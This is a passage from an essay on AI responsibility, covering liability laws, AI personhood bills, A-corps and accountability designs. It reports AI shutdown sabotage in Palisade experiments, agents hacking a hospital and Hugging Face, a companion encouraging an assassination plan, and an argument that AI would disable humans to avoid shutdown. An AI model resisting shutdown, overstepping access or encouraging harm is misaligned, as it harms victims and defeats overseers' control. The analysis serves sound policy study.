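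The second message leaves out any show of remorse and is more useful to Tom. It also makes a promise, which will be as empty as the one it replaces if nobody on the support desk knows about Tom, so the company has to change its staffing as well as its wording.

The policy allows a company to apologise through an automated message if somebody with the authority to do so has approved the apology and the company accepts the consequences. It doesn't allow a system to make up remorse of its own, as Grok did for the user who asked for it.

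How much would a change of wording do? The experiments that Freire and colleagues review suggest that it depends on which words change:

- Cohn and colleagues compared a system that used "I" with one that wrote "the system". The "I" didn't make people see it as more human overall.
- Park and colleagues found that language expressing felt empathy made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.
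- Araujo found that a chatbot with a human name, informal language and a conversational manner seemed more human than a machine-like one. He changed all of these together, so nobody can tell which mattered.
- Petersen and Almor found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators.

The last result is the most relevant to blame. The others suggest that claims of emotion, such as "I feel terrible about this", are probably a better target for a ban than the word "I". But Freire and colleagues warn that few studies change the human-like framing directly, and that much of the evidence comes from short tasks or one-time surveys.

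The apology's effect on customers also matters more here than whether it seems human. A company could randomly send half its customers the apology and half the error report, then count how many in each group claimed their costs. If the apology led fewer people to claim, that would be a strong reason to drop it, even if customers preferred it. They might well prefer it in some cases, as participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study preferred warmth after the bad career advice.

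### Laws that deny personhood

Better wording won't make a reluctant company pay for harm its AI agent causes. Suppose Leila's company tells an AI agent to find out when patients' appointments end, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computer to get the times. The appointment system crashes, and a patient misses urgent treatment. Who has to answer for the harm depends on where it happens.

Several American states have ruled out treating AI as an agent by denying it legal personhood. Idaho has done so since 1 July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee passed a similar law in April 2026. FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation, summarises that law as excluding AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the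 word "person" in the state's code.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it seems to have stalled in the Senate. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that in June the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking about bringing back some of his ideas in new versions. Bills were also pending that month in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington.

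The sponsors have given various reasons. Tennessee's cited chatbots that had appeared on election ballots and companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Maynard said that AI should "not replace human responsibility", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), and that it should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

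Saying that a hammer isn't a person doesn't settle whether the carpenter or the manufacturer should pay when its head flies off. The same is true of AI systems. In Tennessee the hospital couldn't sue the agent, and it would need some other law to win against Leila's company. Air Canada lost its case without any statute denying that AI systems are persons.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do much more. As introduced, it would make the owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI system responsible for any harm the system causes, even if someone misused it. A developer or manufacturer could also be liable if a defect caused the harm. Any attempt to hold the system itself liable would be void, and calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone. A court could also hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough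 money to pay for damage, which is one way to avoid responsibility.

Under this bill, Leila's company would have to answer for the break-in. The bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar anyone from considering them conscious. The liability rules would work without either provision, just as the law can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without declaring that dogs don't feel pain.

### Laws that decide who pays

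California has chosen a narrower rule. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. So Leila's company couldn't tell a Californian court that it isn't liable because the agent broke in on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that something else caused the crash, or that the hospital was partly at fault. The law therefore rules out a bad excuse but leaves a real responsibility gap, because a negligence claim may still fail if nobody could have known what the agent might do.

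The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further because an injured person doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Where a system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer that still controls a system can also be liable for a defect that appears later through an update or the system's own learning.

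If the delay injured the patient, she could use this directive against the agent's developer. Only human beings can claim under it, so the hospital could not. The directive doesn't cover every unforeseeable harm, since a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have helped victims get evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital would therefore have to rely on its country's national law.

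Criminal law raises a different difficulty because the main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have broken in intentionally or knowingly. In 2026 AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers, apparently without anyone intending it. Some legal experts think these cases would be extremely hard to prove, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which wouldn't include a developer that was only careless.

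On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to change this. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

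Calling the agent reckless is odd, since recklessness is a state of mind and the bill's purpose is to treat agents as products. Hawley, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, instead attributes the recklessness to how companies design agents and how users deploy them. On that reading, Leila's company could be guilty if it knew the agent might break in and let it run anyway.

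None of this stops companies from passing the cost to each other. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If Leila signed such terms, her small company might have to pay for a loss that the developer was much better placed to prevent. Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, includes a part on unconscionable limits to liability, meaning contract terms too unfair for a court to enforce.

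### Paying without being at fault

Strict liability means having to pay for a harm whether or not one was careless. It is the surest way to compensate victims, but it can look like blaming the innocent. Suppose Leila's company and the developer had both taken every known precaution. Making either of them pay for the crash might seem as unfair as blaming Nadia for the lorry that hit her car.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger's owner who is at fault because he didn't lock the cage. But in many places, someone who keeps a tiger must by law pay for the harm it does even if she locked the cage properly. Holding her liable needn't express any blame. She chose to bring an unusual danger into the neighbourhood for her own purposes, so it is fairer for her to bear the cost than for the person the tiger mauled. The same reasoning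 applies to a company that profits from running an agent nobody can fully predict.

Insurance separates payment from blame even more clearly, because an insurer can pay the hospital without anyone deciding that Leila did wrong. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a panel in Washington in October 2026 discussed mandatory insurance for AI catastrophes, modeled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

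Punishment is different because it expresses blame. The panel also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The Hawley-Murphy bill is partly consistent with this warning, since it requires a failure to take reasonable safeguards. But a developer that only "had reason to know" of the danger may have been merely careless, and Murphy has said that heads of AI companies could face prison. A fairer rule would reserve prison for those who knew the risk and ignored it, and make the rest pay damages.

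Even then, strict liability would leave a retribution gap if no person was at fault. Defenders of the policy can only tell the patient's family that many accidents leave such a gap, and that resenting the agent would give them just the appearance of a culprit.

### People who respond anyway

Users may keep resenting and thanking AI systems whatever designers and lawmakers do. Chloe knew that her companion was an algorithm and still quarrelled with it. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which students took week-long programming workshops on Amazon's Alexa. Afterwards the students thought Alexa was more intelligent, felt closer to it, and didn't see it as significantly less human. So explaining how a system works may not end such feelings.

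New York requires companies that run AI companions to remind users every three hours during long sessions that they aren't talking to a human, but Chloe already knew that. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested more disruptive methods, such as having a chatbot step out of character from time to time, or regularly asking users to adjust its personality so that they remember somebody constructed it. These might work better, but many people would find them annoying and switch to another product.

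The policy can still do a lot without changing how anyone feels. If Tom swears at his agent and the software forwards his complaint to someone who can refund him, his anger has reached someone who can respond to it. Designers would have more reason to worry about a system that kept apologising until he gave up.

Companies have a commercial reason to make products that people feel close to, so a voluntary design rule would probably fail first in companion apps, where it matters most. Holding those companies liable wouldn't solve this, because users who love their AI companions may never complain.

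### If a system really were a moral agent

The most serious objection is that the policy would be unjust to a system that was a moral agent. If everyone treated Nadia as a faulty appliance, Tom would complain to her employer when she broke her promise, and nobody would ask for her reasons or accept her apology. She would escape a lot of blame, but people would be refusing to treat her as someone who could answer for herself. Taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude for a short time can be a relief from involvement, but it would insult Nadia if people never took any other attitude toward her.

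Bryson replies that people shouldn't build such a system. That may be right, but someone may still build one by accident, or on purpose in a country with different rules. Telling that system that nobody should have built it would not answer its complaint.

A better reply is that most of the legal part could stay. Employers pay for harm done by employees who are undoubtedly moral agents, so California's rule and the European directive would not insult an artificial moral agent. The declarations are harder to defend. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects that none of the state personhood laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific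 assessment should trigger a review. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops.

Rost is mainly concerned with consciousness, but a review would need to consider moral agency separately, since a system might have one without the other. The design part of the policy could also destroy some of the evidence a review would need. If developers trained a system always to describe itself as a tool and never to apologise or object to blame, it would produce the same modest error reports whether or not it was a moral agent. Developers who adopt the policy should therefore keep versions without that training for independent researchers to study.

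## Bringing AI systems fully in

Even if researchers found a system that could understand a moral demand and change because of it, Tom couldn't treat it as he treats Nadia. He knows where to find her next week, and she owns things she wouldn't want to lose. She can explain why she went to the coast, and if Tom let her down, she could complain about him. An AI system can do little of this unless people arrange it.

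Some lawyers and computer scientists have begun to design such arrangements, mostly because they expect AI agents to cause harm that no human could easily have prevented. Few of them claim that the systems are moral agents. Their critics fear that making AI systems easier to hold responsible will help owners escape responsibility.

### Which thing to blame

Nadia has one body and one life, so it is clear whom to blame for the broken promise. But when Tom's agent reports a false booking, he could blame at least three things. The model is the set of parameters that the developer trained. A running copy is that model at work on one task, with its own instructions and input text. A persona is the character that the user interacts with, which has a name, a manner and perhaps some stored memories.

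Users usually have the persona in mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a companion called Sarai on the app Replika. In December 2021 he told Sarai he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. Sarai replied that it was impressed, called his purpose wise and assured him he could do it. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a human who said these things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. But Chail had created Sarai himself on a company's software, and it is hard to say whether the culprit would still have existed if the company had given the same software a new name and manner the next day.

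Running copies are easier to define but harder to count. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part. Blaming the copies would mean about 700 culprits, each of which could disappear as soon as its task ended. Blaming the model would leave only one culprit, but if all the agents ran the same model, about 500 copies of it did not take part. One could also treat the 700 as a single group agent, as List treats a company, though this group would have lasted only as long as the attack.

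Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law should look for whatever shares a set of goals, because a penalty works only if it gets in the way of the offender's goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty misbehaves, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Then Anna can confess to everything while Betty carries on, and the law has to punish both.

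Nobody knows which pair of twins the copies of a model resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those models resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This may mean they treat other copies as themselves. But they learned from many stories in which characters fight hardest when death is final, so the result is weak evidence.

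We may be able to identify what a fine would influence by looking for shared goals, but Tom also wants something that remembers what it did to him. The best candidate is probably a long-lived agent made up of a model, its memory and its job, but even that can change piece by piece. If the company replaces the model in March and clears most of the memory in June, nobody can say exactly when the agent that owed Tom an apology stopped existing.

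### A company run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues think the law can get around this puzzle with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It would link everything an AI system does to a human being, which they call thin identity. It would also sort AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, which they call thick identity, so that the law can act on the units directly.

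They think the second job matters because owners can't watch everything their agents do. If a supermarket employee kills someone, the law may hold the supermarket responsible for hiring or supervising him badly, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the death more easily than anyone else. Krook, however, finds holding AI agents responsible for crimes unsatisfying in practice, and would put liability on users, developers and the people whom agents hire for physical errands.

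Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry would record its owner and a digital key, which works like a signature that nobody can forge. The AI system managing the A-corp could use the key to issue permits that grant narrower powers.

If the company behind Tom's booking agent set up an A-corp for it, the managing system might send out twenty copies, some allowed only to read timetables and one allowed to spend up to £100. Before accepting a payment, the transport firm's computer would check the copy's permit against the registry. If a copy sent Tom a false confirmation under its permit, the A-corp would legally be the sender. It couldn't argue that the copy had gone beyond its instructions, because the law wouldn't recognise the copy as a separate agent. Tom could sue the A-corp and find out who owned it.

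With A-corps, no one would need to decide whether the twenty copies were one agent or twenty. Arbel and colleagues expect the right grouping to emerge from self-interest. An AI system needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and a manager that shared its key with a system with different goals could lose both. So managers would give wide powers only to systems they trusted. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money, and those that survived would behave more and more like single agents.

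Badly run companies disappear that way, but they often leave unpaid debts behind, so people like Tom would bear some of the losses while the market sorted good A-corps from bad ones. The proposal also gives Tom a defendant, but not a wrongdoer. Arbel and colleagues say that when they write of AI systems wanting things, they mean only how the systems behave, and their scheme would work on systems that understood nothing. The A-corp would still owe Tom money after every copy involved had gone, but if its owner had replaced all its AI systems by then, the payment wouldn't be a sign that the culprit had changed.

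The A-corp is most open to the charge of shielding owners because Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an owner normally loses no more than she has invested. They cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case that shows how an owner can use this rule. A man run over by one of Carlton's taxis alleged that Carlton had split his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000 a cab. The state's highest court held that keeping so little money in each company wasn't enough to make Carlton pay personally, though it let the victim try again with different allegations. Splitting up a fleet of AI agents in this way would be much easier.

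Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and minimum capital would discourage this, and that courts should be quick to make owners pay when an A-corp is underfunded or a cover for fraud. They want limited liability partly to persuade people to use A-corps, and would give it up if it worked badly. The registry and the keys would work just as well if owners had to pay every debt in full. So the objection is a good reason to drop limited liability, but not a reason to avoid identifying AI agents.

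AI agents can also be registered without being made legal persons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person. Software would check the agent's actions against a legal document that states what it may do, and cancelling the document would end the agent's authority. An owner couldn't shift responsibility onto the agent, because an object can't have obligations. For the same reason, though, the agent would remain outside the practice of blame and repair, and somebody else would answer for what it did.

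### Something to lose

Some agents may have no owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner's death. The paper uses maritime law as a model. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

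Leibo and colleagues don't think this requires deciding what an AI system really is. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote. It would need an address, meaning a lasting name under which people could find it and make it face consequences, and registration would provide one.

The comparison with ships is imperfect because a ship is valuable and unique, whereas an agent's software may be worth nothing at auction, and other copies may keep running after a court has seized one. A court would therefore usually need access to money. One way to provide it is escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit that neither the agent nor its owner can withdraw, and pays it out if a court orders it to. Another is compulsory insurance, which can cover much larger claims. Insurance is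 better for victims, but it discourages wrongdoing less because the insurer pays. An insurer can restore some of the deterrent by charging more after a claim or refusing to renew the policy.

Deterring an agent can take a penalty much larger than the agent's gain. Suppose an agent can make £10,000 by overcharging patients and has a 20% chance of being caught. It would pay the penalty only one time in five on average, so the penalty must exceed £50,000 to outweigh the gain. But if the agent holds £20,000, a court can't take more than that, which costs the agent £4,000 on average. If the court also takes back the £10,000, the average cost rises to £6,000, which is still less than the gain from overcharging.

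Better detection would help, since a £20,000 penalty is enough once the chance of being caught passes 50%. The prospect of future business would also help. If a court could also close the agent's A-corp, and that A-corp expected to earn another £40,000, the A-corp would stand to lose £60,000 and would do better to stay honest. But an agent whose only task ends on Friday has no future business to lose.

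The owner can make the same calculation. If she takes the profits out every month and leaves £20,000 in the A-corp, she gains from the overcharging and risks only that £20,000. Making her pay whatever the agent can't would threaten someone who may have £50,000, but most of the deterrence would then come from the threat to her money.

The European Parliament considered a similar idea in a 2017 resolution on robotics. It asked the European Commission to look into compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. It suggested that in the long run the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund.

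In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts objected that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that companies were a poor model because human beings direct them. Joanna Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had already warned that people would use electronic persons to avoid liability. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

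The A-corp partly meets the objection about companies because it must have human owners, even though AI systems direct it. Bryson and her colleagues' warning is harder to answer. Insurance and a fund would pay victims without creating a new legal person, so the new status would mainly add another party to sue.

### Accepting a rule and fearing a fine

An agent that is honest only because of penalties resembles Travis, the taxi driver who obeyed the traffic rules only when someone was watching. Arbel and colleagues have put online a simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. They offer it to readers who doubt that AI systems respond to incentives, and it does suggest that models can take penalties into account. But an agent that responds only to penalties will cheat whenever the penalty is too small or the chance of being caught is too low.

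Developers can instead train a system to follow rules for their own sake. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) discusses "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to comply with the law and respect the values behind it. Kolt warns that human lawmakers didn't write laws with such agents in mind, and that AI agents may help write the rules they are supposed to follow.

Training can also teach the wrong lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare a model to a puppy that has learned not to urinate in the living room but thinks the bedroom is allowed. They conclude that the law still needs penalties for whatever training misses. That seems right as policy, but for membership in the moral community, accepting norms matters more than being deterred by penalties. Nadia would have little claim to be Tom's friend if she kept her promises only when she expected a large enough penalty for breaking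 them.

Researchers could test for acceptance by giving an agent chances to cheat that offer large gains and seem impossible to detect. If the agent refused even when the task was unfamiliar, deterrence couldn't explain the refusal. The researchers would have to make sure that the agent hadn't recognised the test.

A company might also use such training as an excuse, arguing that it taught its agent to obey the law, so the crime was the agent's own. Even if that were true, the company could still have to pay, as employers normally do for their staff. Ohio's bill would rule out this excuse.

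### Giving an account

Tom may care more about finding out what happened than about a penalty. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask how software could explain its own conduct and ask others to explain theirs. They describe this process in three phases. First, the agent reports what it did. Then the person or system entitled to an account questions it. Finally, the questioner reaches a judgment and may order a remedy, which could be correcting the failure, compensating the victim, imposing a sanction or changing the rules to prevent a repeat.

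Before anything goes wrong, the agent has to start keeping records of what it knew at each decision, which options it considered, why it chose one and what followed. It also has to decide how much of this to share, because few people could make sense of the whole record.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with an imaginary earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and injured people get much worse. The human operator asks the robot why it didn't request a new aerial survey. It answers that its rules allow this only when the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance. A few days later several drones break down, and the operator's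 supervisor finds that nobody consulted a technician.

In this story, the robot's account helps people find a fault in its rules. It doesn't protect the operator, who also has to explain his own decision. The robot is answerable in a limited way, but it isn't accountable, because nobody blames or punishes it.

The robot can also give its reason easily because it has an explicit rule about maps. A language model usually has no such rule stored anywhere, so its stated reasons are harder to check. Having an agent keep its own records would only partly help, because those records can also give the wrong reasons. Separate software should log what the agent read and did, and investigators should check the agent's stated reasons against that log.

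Anthropic tries to train its model Claude to have the right attitude to mistakes. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. After a mistake, Claude should care about the consequences, take ownership of what it did and try to learn from it, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment.

This requires more than a polite apology, and it is close to what Tom wanted from Nadia. But a model trained to write like someone who owns her mistakes will write that way whether or not it owns anything, so Tom can learn little from its words. Claude also controls only part of the learning, since Anthropic decides how to train later versions. If people accepted Claude's ownership of a mistake in place of Anthropic's, the company could avoid responsibility, even if it had written the document sincerely.

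### When the agent holds the user to account

A full member of the practice can also complain about other people. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships*, propose that an AI agent's support should depend on how the user behaves. They suggest three responses:

- **Distancing.** The agent becomes less warm or offers only basic help, for instance when a user keeps insulting it.
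- **Disengaging.** It refuses a request, such as one for advice on cheating in an exam.
- **Discouraging.** It tells the user what is wrong with a request and invites him to think again.

The agent's response should be in proportion to the offence and should normally start mild. Lange and colleagues accept that norms of politeness differ between cultures. They add that a general-purpose agent has no clear role, which makes it hard to know which norms it should apply.

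They give three reasons for the proposal: it could stop users harming themselves, prevent bad habits from spreading to their dealings with people, and protect third parties. None of these reasons is that the user has wronged the agent. In Strawson's terms, an agent designed this way would show something like indignation on behalf of others, but would have no resentment of its own. It could hold Tom to account for how he treated his neighbour, but it could complain about how he treated the agent itself only if he were able to wrong it.

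The proposal could easily work against the people whom agents have let down. Suppose Tom swears at his agent after the missed appointment and the agent responds by offering only basic help. Tom then gets worse service from the system that failed him, and the company gets fewer complaints. Lange and colleagues do say that an agent should consider context and intent. A company could go further and guarantee that swearing would never cut off a customer's access to a refund or a member of staff. The staff member should also be able to overrule the agent, since otherwise the agent would be judging Tom without answering to anyone itself.

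### Rights in exchange for duties

If an AI system were a moral patient, it would be unjust to give it Nadia's duties and none of her protection. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three lawyers and philosophers behind the A-corp, offer a reason for rights that applies even if no AI system can be wronged. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) is about future systems that can make long-term plans and have goals people don't share. The argument runs roughly as follows:

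1. People could switch such a system off or retrain it whenever they liked, so it would do better to disable them first.
2. People would know this, so they would do better to disable the system before it acted.
3. Both sides are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as the equivalent of defecting.
4. If the system could own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harmed it, the two sides could trade in small steps over a long time.
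5. Each side would then gain more from continuing to trade than from attacking, so both would have a reason to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one many animals have, would do little for human safety because it wouldn't give an AI system an incentive to cooperate. Economic rights would give it that incentive. They would also make its duties easier to enforce, since a court can't fine a system that isn't allowed to own money.

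The weak point is step 5. Trade keeps the peace only while people have something the system wants and can't simply take. A system that could seize a factory without risk wouldn't need to buy what the factory made. Trade might also make the system rich enough to win a fight it would have lost earlier. Arbel and colleagues answer a similar worry about A-corps by saying that if one turned on people, the others would help defend the legal order, since they would profit from its stability. That is possible, but A-corps running the same model as the attacker might have more in common with it than with its victims.

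The A-corp wouldn't give AI systems the rights that Salib and Goldstein's argument needs. The A-corp could own money and sue, but the AI systems running it would have no legal standing. Its owner could take out the profits and close it down. Arbel and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a sensible owner might "pay" the AI systems by letting them spend some of the funds on their own goals. But a permission the owner can withdraw at any time gives them little reason to trust her. For step 4 to work, the AI systems would need rights that held against the owner too.

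Those rights would make the shield much stronger. If an owner can't take money back from her agent, her creditors can't easily reach it either. If Leila's company were about to lose a case against a hospital, it might transfer its savings to its booking agent. Courts can already undo transfers that debtors make to cheat their creditors, but only if somebody notices the transfer in time.

An owner who couldn't overrule her agent or use its money could also say, with some justification, that she no longer controlled it. Legislators could still require whoever created the agent to guarantee its debts, perhaps for its first ten years. Few companies would create an independent agent on those terms unless they were very confident about how it would behave.
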